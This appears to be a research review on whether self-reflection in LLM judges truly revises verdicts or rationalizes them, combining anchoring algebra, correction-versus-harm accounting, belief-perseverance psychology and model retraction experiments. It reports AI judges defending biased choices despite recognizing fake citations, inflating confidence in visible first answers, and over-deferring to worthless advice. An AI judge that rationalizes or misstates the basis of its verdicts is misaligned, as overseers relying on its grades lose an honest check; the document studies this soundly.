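# Does self-reflection in AI judges revise verdicts or rationalize them?

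## How a judge's second look is set up and what would count as revision

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another model. Developers use judges because human graders are usually too slow and expensive to read every conversation a chatbot has. The judge receives criteria and an output, and returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation.

Many pipelines add a reflection step, in which the judge reviews its own verdict before anyone acts on it. This requires at least one more model call, and whether the call is worthwhile depends on what the model does in it. The model may judge the case again from the start, adjust its first score slightly, or defend a verdict that was never going to change. All three can produce the same score and the same confident explanation, so telling them apart requires some definitions, a little algebra and a comparison that an ordinary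 pipeline does not include.

### From item to final score

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines a judge as a model with a prompt that gives it criteria or a rubric to apply. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) count each model-prompt pair as a separate judge, and in their tests the best prompt differed from model to model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes the two main forms of verdict. In direct assessment, the judge gives one output an absolute score, and in pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same instruction.

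Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* (June 2025) describes LACE, a judge that the grocery-delivery company Instacart uses on its own customer-support chatbot. LACE marks whole conversations against True/False criteria under headings such as answer correctness and chat efficiency, and collects a rationale for the marks. Instacart tried three designs. The first was a single pass. The second was reflection, in which the model evaluates the chat, looks for biases or gaps in its own evaluation, and revises. The third was a debate between a simulated customer and a simulated support agent, with a further model call to rule on it. The post reports accuracy above 90% for debate on criteria that depend on context but gives no accuracy figure for reflection, so it doesn't show whether the second look helped.

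One conversation from the post can serve as a test case. A customer writes that the shopper handling an order is not responding, and the chatbot explains how to message the shopper in the app. The customer types "Representative", and the chatbot replies that specialists are available but there may be a wait, then asks whether it can help first. The customer answers, "Continue where we left off", and the chatbot repeats its previous message word for word. LACE flagged the chat for losing context and inefficiency.

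Suppose a judge has to grade how badly the chatbot lost the thread, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The scale and the scores below are invented for illustration. A two-pass judge works like this:

1. The first prompt contains the conversation, the rubric and the scale.
2. The model returns a first verdict with reasons: 2, because the chatbot gave usable instructions and offered a specialist.
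3. The second prompt contains all of this again, including the 2 and the reasons for it, and asks the model to check them for mistakes.
4. The model observes that the last reply ignored the customer's request, and returns a 3. The pipeline records the 3.

Designs differ mainly in what goes back into the prompt at step 3. Biskupski and Kleber give the same model its original task and its complete first output, and tell it to correct any errors in the explanation or the verdict. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the step in two. A critique call receives the judge's choice but not its reasoning and checks for signs of bias, and the judge then reconsiders in light of the critique. *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "reflection" for a quite different process, in which a specially trained judge produces eight separate judgments of the same case, compares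 its own analyses with the one it was most confident in, and takes a vote among the winners. The judge is not given a single first verdict to approve. This is important because a first verdict can directly influence the second pass only if the prompt for that pass contains it.

### Three accounts of the second pass

The move from 2 to 3 has at least three possible explanations. Under *independent reassessment*, the model worked through the conversation again and arrived at 3, and would have arrived there whatever the first verdict had been. Under *anchoring-and-adjustment*, it started from the 2 and moved in the direction of the evidence, but stopped early. *Rationalization* means that the reasons serve to defend a verdict that they did not produce. It fits a revised score less naturally than an unchanged one, though a small concession can be part of a defence. The three accounts make different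 predictions:

| | Final verdict | Confidence | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reassessment | Matches a fresh re-judgment, whatever first verdict the prompt contains | Follows the evidence, with no bonus for the option already chosen | Come from the case, and stay the same if an experimenter swaps the first verdict |
| Anchoring-and-adjustment | Falls between the first verdict and a fresh one, and shifts when the first verdict shifts | Moves only part of the way to the level a fresh judgment would have | May cite real evidence, but give it too little weight |
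| Rationalization | Typically stays put | Rises without new evidence (choice-supportive bias) | Support whichever verdict the prompt contains |

A *fresh re-judgment* is a second judgment of the same case without the first verdict in view. Without one, an unchanged verdict is almost uninformative. A judge that returns a verdict of 2 twice may have checked thoroughly and found nothing wrong, started from 2 and failed to adjust, or been committed to 2 throughout. We can't tell which from the judge's reasons alone, since a fluent justification can accompany any of the three.

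A judge's verdict can conflict with the reasons it gives. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that assessed claims on which the evidence conflicted, listing the evidence for and against before ruling. In most cases where a judge wrongly chose one side, its own list already included evidence for the other. Yin and colleagues found something similar when judges reviewed verdicts they had already given. The judges had compared pairs of answers in which the wrong answer carried a fabricated academic citation. In their critiques, they typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still labelled their original choice unbiased. This looks like rationalization, but it may be partly due to the prompt, which asked whether bias had influenced the choice, not whether the choice was right. To show that the stated reasons did not produce the verdict, experimenters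 need faithfulness tests, in which they alter the reasons or the inputs behind them and check whether the verdict changes.

More than one of these accounts can also be true at once. Research on how people take advice has the same problem. People give their own first estimate too much weight, and *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two mechanisms that can operate together. People anchor on their first estimate, and they have access to their own justifications but not to the adviser's. A model judge that rereads its first score along with its first reasons is susceptible to both. It may also reassess some cases and simply approve its first verdict in others, in which case no single account describes its average behaviour.

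### How hard the first score pulls

For numerical scores, a simple model captures the range from full independence to no movement at all:

second score = *w* × first score + (1 − *w*) × fresh score

The weight *w* is the share of the final score that comes from the first one. At *w* = 0 the second pass is an independent reassessment, and at *w* = 1 it repeats the first score. In the chatbot case, the first score was 2 and the second was 3. If a fresh re-judgment gives 4, then 3 = 2*w* + 4(1 − *w*), so *w* = 0.5 and the judge moved halfway from its first score to the fresh one. The weight describes only the final score, not the reason for it, so a judge with *w* = 1 might be rationalizing its first score or copying it without trying to defend it.

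Psychologists use nearly the same arithmetic. In their experiments, a person makes an estimate *A*, receives a recommendation *R*, and makes a second estimate *B*. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) give the weight of advice as (*B* − *A*)/(*R* − *A*) in their paper *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. If the judge's fresh score replaces the recommendation, this ratio equals 1 − *w*. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advice that seemed poor and 48% of the way towards advice that seemed good. That corresponds to a weight of 0.68 to 0.52 on their own first estimate. The comparison with judges is loose, because the advice came from someone else, while a judge's fresh score comes from the same model.

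Two cautions from that literature apply here. First, the weight is undefined when the two inputs agree, because sticking and switching then look identical. *Belief Revision and Delusions* dropped 2.33% of answers for this reason. Second, an average weight can hide differences between cases. Love and colleagues point out that someone who ignores advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30% has a mean weight of advice of 0.3 without ever compromising. Likewise, a judge with an average *w* of 0.7 could be reassessing three cases in ten from scratch and leaving the rest alone, which only the distribution across cases would show.

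The larger difficulty is that an ordinary pipeline never records the fresh score. It records only the first score, 2, and the second score, 3, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, *w* and the fresh score. If the fresh score would have been 3, then *w* = 0. If it would have been 4, *w* = 0.5, and if 5, *w* is about 0.67. Collecting thousands of first and second scores does not solve this. A chatbot conversation that went badly wrong tends to get a high severity score both on the first pass and in any fresh judgment, so the first and second scores are correlated even in a judge with *w* = 0.

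An experimenter can separate the first score's influence from the judge's fresh assessment in two ways. One is to manipulate the first score, putting a 1 in the prompt in one run and a 5 in another while keeping everything else the same. If the first score has a weight *w* of 0.5 and the fresh score is 4, the second scores are 2.5 and 4.5. Dividing the difference between them by the difference between the planted scores gives 2/4 = 0.5, which is *w*, whatever the fresh score is. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) used this method, with randomly drawn prior scores and a baseline without any score. The other way is to hide the first verdict and observe the second, as Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues did with quiz questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). The two methods measure slightly different things. A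 planted score comes without the reasons the judge would have written for it, so it may influence the second score less than a real first verdict does.

In a control on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Yin and colleagues told the critic either that the judgment was its own or that it came from a different model. The results differed by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is good evidence against a bias towards judgments labelled as one's own. But the earlier choice was in the prompt both times, so the comparison cannot measure how much that choice influenced the outcome.

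For years, psychologists using the free-choice experiment overlooked that noise in ratings can look like a change of preference. In the experiment, which dates from the 1950s, participants rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item goes up and the rejected one goes down, which researchers took as proof that choosing changes preferences. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) explains the flaw in this inference, which Chen and Risen had identified. Because ratings are noisy, two items can get equal ratings even when a participant prefers one of them. The choice reveals that preference, and the second rating reflects it again. Izuma and Murayama simulated participants whose preferences never changed and still obtained the classic pattern. They also pooled the four studies that had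 dealt with the problem, for instance by making people choose blindly or only after both ratings. An effect remained, but it was 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 found in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional experiments.

### Repairs and breakages

The weight shows how far a verdict moves, but determining whether the move is an improvement requires a reference answer, such as a human label. For verdicts that are either right or wrong, *a* is the accuracy of the first pass. The correction rate *c* is the share of wrong first verdicts that the second pass makes right, and the harm rate *h* is the share of right first verdicts that it makes wrong.

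Out of *N* verdicts, (1 − *a*)*N* start out wrong and the second pass repairs *c*(1 − *a*)*N* of them. Another *aN* start out right, and it breaks *haN* of those. Subtract the breakages from the repairs, divide by *N*, and the change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*

Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that this is an accounting identity, which holds exactly for any set of cases scored by the same rule before and after.

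A second look can lower accuracy even when the correction rate is twice the harm rate. If a judge gets 700 of 1,000 verdicts right, a 20% correction rate fixes 60 of the 300 wrong verdicts, while a 10% harm rate makes 70 of the 700 right ones wrong. Accuracy falls from 70% to 69%.

Results from Yin and colleagues illustrate the formula. On 500 pairs with fake citations, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78.8% correctly and got 106 wrong. The second pass corrected 28 of these errors and introduced none, so *c* was 26.4% and *h* was zero. The formula gives a gain of 0.212 × 0.264, or 5.6 points, which matches the measured rise in accuracy to 84.4%.

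Setting the change to zero gives the break-even condition:

*c*/*h* = *a*/(1 − *a*)

At 70% accuracy the correction rate has to be 2.33 times the harm rate, and in the worked example it was only twice as large. Reitich notes that the multiple is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. It rises because a more accurate judge has fewer wrong verdicts to fix and more correct ones to spoil. At 95%, a harm rate above one in nineteen, about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the second pass corrects every error.

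Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied question answering and mathematics, with models revising their own answers rather than judging others'. Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on yes/no reading questions each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The small model also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the large model. Even so, the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points and the large model's fell by 1.1, because the small model started at about 17% accuracy and had few right answers to lose, while the large one started at about 89%.

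Total scores before and after a review don't show how many errors it corrected or how many it introduced. Reitich reworks an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. The net loss of eight could mean that the review corrected none of the nine original errors and introduced eight new ones, or that it corrected all nine and introduced seventeen.

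An apparent correction may also be only a change of format. If a scoring program cannot read the format of the first answer, it may mark that answer wrong, then count the same answer as a correction when the second pass gives it in a readable form. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these format effects from changes of content in small and mid-sized models, and warns that one can be mistaken for the other.

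### Why counting flips settles little

The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ after the second pass, is the easiest thing to measure because it needs no reference answers. But it is not a reliable measure of how open-minded or stubborn a judge is.

For two-way verdicts the flip rate is (1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*. It adds repairs and breakages together, whereas the change in accuracy is repairs minus breakages. The worked example has 130 flips in 1,000, or 13%. A judge with 130 repairs and no breakages would have the same flip rate and reach 83% accuracy, while one with 130 breakages and no repairs would fall to 57%. With more than two possible verdicts, a change from one wrong answer to another adds a flip without affecting accuracy. A judge that was right every time should never flip. A flip rate of zero can even be an artefact of the software. In one of Zhang's mathematics runs, the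 model had to answer "keep" or "change", and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 432 of the 1,319 cases, a default rule kept the original answer.

Judges also change their verdicts without any reflection. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs and found that verdicts flipped even at temperature 0. The flip rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge. On the cases where the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict at least once, the rate was around 40%.

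Definitions of flip rate vary between papers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports a mean of 13.6% for two small OpenAI judges at temperature 1, on pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. This figure is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the majority verdict. The chance that two runs differ from each other is higher. If 14% of runs give the minority verdict on a pair, two runs picked at random will differ about 24% of the time. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the variation may come from order rather than chance.

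Rerunning a judge without any reflection repairs as many verdicts as it breaks, on average. Suppose a judge gets a certain case right with probability *p* on every run. The chance of a wrong verdict followed by a right one is (1 − *p*)*p*, and the chance of the reverse is *p*(1 − *p*), which is the same. The worked example, with 60 repairs and 70 breakages, looks very much like the result of such a rerun, because a gap of 10 among 130 changes is well within chance.

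This is why a study of reflection needs fresh re-judgments as a baseline, preferably several per case, since each one is noisy. Stability alone is not an adequate substitute. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions two small judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of human raters. The baseline can also change how a success looks. Claude Opus 4.6 made its 28 repairs without any breakages. But when Yin and colleagues had the same model judge the cases from scratch, with a warning about authority cues in the prompt, it got 62 of the same 106 errors right. The two prompts differed in wording and content, so the gap does not measure *w*. It does mean that the model could correctly judge more than half of the cases it had first got wrong, and that the second look missed most of these.

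## Why people keep a belief after its evidence is withdrawn

A judge can miss an error on a second look because its first verdict no longer depends on the evidence that led to it. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1970s as *belief perseverance*, which means keeping a belief after learning that the evidence behind it was worthless. Their standard method is the debriefing experiment, in which they give participants invented evidence, let them form a belief, reveal that the evidence was invented, and then measure what the participants still believe.

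When experimenters reveal that all the evidence that produced a belief was false, the belief should go back to where it started. This gives them a clear standard, whereas it's hard to say how far someone should move after hearing a good counterargument.

### Suicide notes and firefighters

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments in which a total of 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, were asked to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, then explained that they had chosen this feedback at random beforehand. Participants understood and accepted the explanation, yet the feedback still strongly influenced how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future.

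In the second experiment, observers who watched the session and overheard the debriefing also kept their impressions of the participant's ability, so hurt or flattered pride can't be the whole explanation. A "process" debriefing, in which the experimenters also discussed belief perseverance itself, worked better and generally removed participants' mistaken views of themselves. A plain instruction may do less for a model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research finding that judges still move towards earlier scores after being told to disregard them.

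*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested whether people keep a general theory after its evidence is withdrawn, as they kept beliefs about a particular person in the suicide-note experiments. Sixty Stanford undergraduates received case histories of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, with each man's answers to a test of risk taking. The successful firefighter took risks in half of the booklets and was cautious in the rest. Participants wrote a page explaining the link between risk taking and success. Two thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had made up the crucial data, had shown other people the opposite pattern, and did not know the true relationship.

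Afterwards, participants estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. Debriefed participants who had read about a successful risk-taker put successful firefighters 36.0 percentage points higher than unsuccessful ones. Those who had read about a successful cautious man put them 1.3 points lower, and ten controls who had seen no cases put them 25.5 points higher. The gap between the two debriefed groups was about 37 points, compared with 66 points without debriefing. When Anderson and colleagues combined their three measures of belief, the reduction from debriefing was not statistically significant.

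Everyone in that experiment who saw the cases had written an explanation. A second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether the writing mattered. One third wrote an explanation before the debriefing, one third were debriefed without writing anything, and one third neither wrote an explanation nor were debriefed. The table shows the difference in beliefs between students who saw one set of cases and those who saw the other, calculated from the group averages.

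| Gap between the "risk succeeds" and "caution succeeds" groups | No debriefing, no explanation | Debriefing, no explanation | Explanation, then debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices by successful minus unsuccessful firefighters (points) | 111.4 | 53.5 | 74.3 |
| The same, for new test questions (points) | 80.6 | 36.0 | 67.6 |
| Predictions about four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

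Dividing each gap after debriefing by the gap without debriefing gives a rough measure of how much of the belief remained. Between 15% and 48% remained without a written explanation, and between 67% and 84% with one. This is the same calculation as planting a 1 and a 5 in a judge's prompt and comparing the second scores. The percentages are imprecise because each average comes from only ten people. The effect of explaining was significant on the combined measure but not on the first measure alone.

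The second experiment also had no group that wrote an explanation and then skipped the debriefing. Its results therefore can't show whether writing made the belief stronger to begin with or made it harder to give up once the evidence was withdrawn.

### How an explanation outlives its evidence

Anderson and colleagues propose a mechanism that begins when a person notices a pattern and looks for a reason. Someone who reads about a successful risk-taker might picture a firefighter running into a burning building while a timid colleague stands by. The opposite case might lead a reader to picture a careful firefighter weighing the danger while a reckless one gets people killed. Both stories are plausible, and each person built theirs to fit the case they read.

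When the experimenters then withdraw the case, the person's story still gives a reason why brave (or careful) firefighters should do better, because the story doesn't depend on the case. Nothing in the debriefing prompts the person to construct the opposite story, so they have no alternative to weigh against the first. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a scientist who works out why early humans might have lived in a certain region, and still thinks they likely did after the fossil that prompted the idea turns out to be worthless.

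Participants' written explanations support this account. Some gave a general principle, while others just restated that the successful man had picked more of the risky options. In the first experiment, the belief persisted more strongly among those who had given a general principle. The correlation was weaker and not significant in the second experiment, but it was still highly significant when Anderson and colleagues pooled the two. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes later studies that also link the availability of causal arguments to perseverance. Having people explain an alternative claim reduces perseverance.

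A judge that writes reasons before reviewing its verdict is like the students who wrote a page about firefighters. In the chatbot example, the judge first gave a 2 because the chatbot had offered usable instructions and a specialist. Suppose the offer of a specialist turns out to have been copied by mistake from another customer's chat, and is deleted from the transcript. If the judge's only written reason was that the chatbot offered a specialist, that reason is gone. But if it wrote that the chatbot "kept track of what the customer needed", the sentence still seems to support a 2, and it doesn't mention the specialist.

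People can't forget an explanation on request, but a developer can leave the judge's reasons out of the second prompt, as Yin and colleagues did for their critic. If explanations affect models as they seem to affect people, a design that includes the reasons, like Biskupski and Kleber's, carries more risk of perseverance. This is only an analogy, since a model's written reasons may have had little to do with its verdict.

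### When persisting is reasonable, and when debriefing works

Keeping a belief after a challenge is often sensible. Someone who has several independent sources for a belief should still hold it after losing one, and Anderson and colleagues point out that it would be a mistake to change one's mind over every stray piece of contrary data. They concede that someone who reads even a worthless case history might think of a real mechanism or of evidence they had overlooked, which would justify some lasting change in belief.

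That defence works for an individual participant but not for the two groups together. The experimenters randomly assigned which pattern each participant saw, and the groups ended up with different beliefs about the same relationship. Risk taking can't be both better and worse for firefighters than people initially thought. Likewise, if randomly planted first verdicts lead judges to different final verdicts on the same case, at least some of those final verdicts must be wrong.

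Anderson and colleagues also considered whether participants had disbelieved the debriefing. In interviews afterwards, participants could describe the debriefing accurately, and none suspected that it was untrue. But they thought the relationship they had explained was the real one. Several worried that the experiment would fail because nobody could be made to believe in the opposite relationship.

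Belief perseverance has appeared in several settings. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier work in which false impressions of someone's persuasiveness or logical ability outlasted the evidence for them, and a 1978 study that found perseverance with the same firefighter materials. But most of the detailed evidence above comes from students in small groups, reasoning about questions on which they had little other information. We can't infer from it how much perseverance to expect from an expert with a strong independent basis for a judgment.

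Corrections can still work. In the false-memory experiment reported in *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants believed before the debriefing that a made-up event had happened to them. That fell to 6.8% immediately afterwards and was 8% three days later. The share with actual false memories fell more slowly, from 13.8% to 11% and then 6%. *Debriefing works* also reports a successful retraction in a fake-news experiment, and stresses that a debriefing has to debunk the specific misinformation because a general one is typically insufficient.

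These results conflict less with the firefighter experiments than they appear to. Telling people that an event never took place directly contradicts their belief, whereas the firefighter debriefing only removed the support for a theory that could still have been true. A test of belief perseverance has to withdraw the evidence without denying the conclusion.

Two other effects are easy to confuse with perseverance. In the *continued influence effect*, people keep using a retracted detail when they reason about an event. *Enhancing misinformation correction* describes the usual experiment, in which researchers give people a series of facts about an unfolding event, retract one, and then ask open questions whose answers may still rely on it. A judge could show this effect by citing a deleted line of the transcript, whether or not its verdict changed. In a *backfire effect*, a correction strengthens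 the mistaken belief. Backfire effects appear to be rare, and researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce them, so there is little reason to expect that correcting a judge will generally strengthen its error, even if the correction often doesn't fully remove it.

### Withdrawing evidence from a model

In a perseverance test, a model gives a verdict on some evidence, the experimenter withdraws part or all of that evidence without asserting the opposite, and the model answers the same question again. To interpret the second answer, the experimenter needs to know what the remaining evidence supports. Ideally, the experimenter also gets a fresh judgment from the same model on the remaining evidence alone, since the model might have reached the same verdict without the withdrawn part.

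AI judges sometimes reach a verdict without the relevant evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) had two judges assess 300 factual claims after replacing the relevant evidence with material about other claims. The 9-billion-parameter judge still reached a verdict on 43 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter judge on 21. Of these verdicts, 33 and 17 respectively matched what the same judge had decided with sufficient evidence. Perseverance can't explain this, because the judges weren't reviewing an earlier verdict. They may have relied on background knowledge or on the wording of the claim. In a retraction test on the same claims, an experimenter who hadn't measured this baseline would mistake such verdicts for stubbornness.

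*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) reports a true retraction test on ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were question answering and logic, not judging. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. For example, if A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, the model chooses B. The next message withdraws B's priority and asks again, while the model can still see the whole conversation, including its first answer. B remains correct because B also has the highest score. In other cases, someone else has the highest score, and the answer should change.

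Unlike the firefighter students, the models in this task usually changed their answer when they should have. Their much more common error was to abandon a correct answer after one of the reasons for it was withdrawn. All ten models started at 100% accuracy. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% when the answer should change and 46.7% when it should stay the same. At most 7% of the answers that should have changed were therefore cases of perseverance.

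The other three tasks were harder, and the models often got the first answer wrong, so errors after the withdrawal are more difficult to interpret:

| Task | Correct at first | Correct when the answer should stay | Correct when it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |
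| Tracking changes in short stories (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |

The models did worse when the answer should change, but only on the short stories. Some of those errors may be perseverance, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model repeated its old answer or gave a new wrong one.

Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When choosing a candidate, Qwen3-14B kept a correct answer only 17.1% of the time but was right in every case that called for a change. Llama-3.1-8B kept a correct answer 91.1% of the time and was right in 96.8% of the cases that called for a change, so a small model can do both.

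After a candidate's priority was withdrawn, some responses left that candidate out entirely and compared the other two, which suggests that the model goes wrong by treating the loss of an advantage as a disqualification. The model may also take the message as a hint that the answer should change, since people rarely withdraw a fact and repeat a question for no reason.

Asking the models to reconsider more carefully made little difference. Park and colleagues tried several instructions on five of the models. When the answer should stay, telling them to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. Telling them to verify their previous answer raised it by 0.8 points, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the answer should change. Having all ten models write brief reasoning before the second answer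 helped far more. On the candidate task, it raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stay and lowered it slightly, from 93.1% to 91.8%, when the answer should change.

This is good evidence that small models can over-revise when someone withdraws a supporting fact, but it's a weak test of the mechanism in the firefighter experiments. The models gave their first answers without explanation, even in runs where they reasoned before the second, so they had no earlier explanation to rely on. A rule about priority and scores also leaves little to explain. A closer test would have a judge write reasons for its verdict, then withdraw the evidence and compare second verdicts with and without those reasons in the prompt.

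"Retraction" has another meaning in this literature, which can make the findings look contradictory. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) uses the word for a model taking back its own answer when no evidence has been withdrawn. It finds that models are generally reluctant to do this, even when they know enough to recognize the mistake. A model can be reluctant to correct itself unprompted and still change its answer too readily after a message that seems to call for a correction.

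### Simulated jurors and an inverted statistic

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Cho-Ying Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors with different backgrounds and politics in 500 invented criminal cases. Each juror chose a verdict from a list of possible charges, with and without a statement in which the defendant explained, apologized or appealed for sympathy. Depending on the model, between 68% and 86% of verdicts had the same severity in both conditions, based on a legal expert's rating of each charge. Most models were between 70% and 80%. This may look like stubbornness, which did not appear in the retraction test. Wu interprets it as a possible form of "decision inertia" and compares it with human jurors who make up their minds early.

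The result doesn't show perseverance, because the statement added to the case without removing the original evidence. A juror who convicts on strong evidence and then hears an emotional plea from the defendant may be right to keep the same verdict. When verdicts did change, they often became harsher, and the statement increased average severity for 15 of the 20 models. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt.

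The simulated jurors also had no first verdict to hold on to. As Wu describes the procedure, each model judged the case with the statement and without it as separate conditions, so "unchanged" means that two fresh judgments on slightly different evidence agreed. Their agreement reflects how little the statement mattered, along with any random variation between runs.

A more basic problem with the comparison to human jurors is that Wu misreports the evidence for it. Wu cites a finding that about 66% to 75% of jurors did not change their first opinion. But in the source, Polavin's *Do Jurors Decide After Opening Statements?* (2022), only 26.7% of 337 jurors in one set of mock trials and 33.2% of 319 in another kept the same leaning from the opening statements onwards. The other 73.3% and 66.8% changed at some point, so Wu seems to have mistaken the share who changed for the share who didn't.

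Wu also repeats the well-known claim that 80% of jurors decide after the opening statements, crediting it to a 1966 book, *The American Jury*. Polavin traces this to a misreading. Hans Zeisel, who co-wrote the book, later wrote an article pointing out that it never mentions opening statements. In Polavin's data, 57% of jurors in the first set finished with the leaning they had after the openings. This is the closest figure to a before-and-after comparison, but those jurors had heard a whole trial and deliberated in between, so it isn't comparable with reading one statement.

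Wu's own test of people is more useful. Twelve Americans without legal training read 25 of the cases, gave a verdict on each, read the defendant's statement and gave a second verdict. They left 70.2% of their verdicts unchanged, compared with 62% to 89% for the models on the same cases. These percentages are similar, but the procedures differed. Unlike the models, the people knew their first verdict and could stick to it. They also had to write a reason only when they changed a verdict, which may have discouraged some changes.

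## What happens when a model can see its own first answer

In the retraction tests, the models could see their first answers while giving their second ones, so the results can't show how much the first answers influenced the second. To isolate this effect, Kumaran and colleagues asked models each quiz question twice and hid the first answer in half of the runs.

### Hiding the first answer

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question offered the true latitude and a false one that was 50% higher or lower, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. On a larger set of similar questions, the model was right 75.6% of the time. A run went as follows:

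1. The model answers a or b, and the experimenters record how confident it is in that option.
2. A second prompt repeats the question and the model's reply, with the chosen letter either visible or replaced by "xx".
3. The same prompt describes an adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer agrees with the model's first answer, opposes it, or is also replaced by "xx".
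4. The model gives its final answer, and the experimenters record its new confidence in the option it chose at first, even if it has now switched.

Kumaran and colleagues invented the adviser, including its answers and accuracy, which let them test every question under all 36 combinations of visibility, advice and accuracy.

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. The experimenters used the probabilities of "a" and "b" to measure the model's confidence, instead of asking the model how confident it was. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the experimenters rescaled them to fit the model's accuracy on 40,000 other questions.

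Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their answer and confidence rating even with the answer sheet covered. A language model's only record of the earlier exchange is the text in its prompt, so deleting the answer from the prompt removes it completely. The hidden condition without advice is therefore close to a fresh re-judgment, although the prompt still mentions an original answer and the option to change it.

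### Fewer changes and more confidence

Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 32.5% of the runs where the answer was hidden and 13.1% of those where it was visible. Most of this gap comes from the runs with opposing advice, where the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the advice agreed with its first answer, the model almost never changed it in either condition.

Without advice, the model never changed an answer it could see. Judging from the averages, it changed about 12% of the answers it couldn't see, because of random variation and small differences between the prompts. Random changes fix about as many answers as they break, so losing them isn't harmful in itself. Seeing the answer is harmful when the model has a good reason to change it and becomes less likely to do so.

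The effect on confidence is easier to interpret because the model learned nothing new in the runs without advice, so its confidence should have stayed the same. It did when the first answer was hidden, to within 0.001 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was visible, the model's confidence in it ended up 0.210 too high, which is an example of choice-supportive bias. Showing the model its answer can't make that answer more likely to be right, so the extra confidence was unjustified.

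### How far advice moves the model

The advice results look like the opposite of stubbornness. Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule prescribes. The rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, based on its probability beforehand and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false.

Suppose the model is 80% confident in b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy says a. If b is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of saying a. If b is wrong, the chance was 70%. The model's confidence in b should now be

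(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

The model's confidence should fall by 0.17, from 0.80 to 0.63, and it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B moved on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes after opposing advice. In this example, its confidence would fall by 0.43, to 0.37, and it would switch to a. If the adviser had agreed, confidence should have risen from 0.80 to 0.90. The average ratio for agreeing advice was 1.095, which would raise it to 0.91.

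Under Bayes' rule, a model answering a two-option question should switch to the adviser's answer only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With an adviser that was 70% accurate, Gemma should have switched only at confidence below 0.70, but it switched more than half the time at any confidence below 0.96. With a 60% adviser the cut-off was 0.92 instead of 0.60, and with a 50% adviser it was 0.77 instead of 0.50. Gemma often followed the 50% adviser even though the prompt stated that 50% was chance level, which made that adviser's answers worthless.

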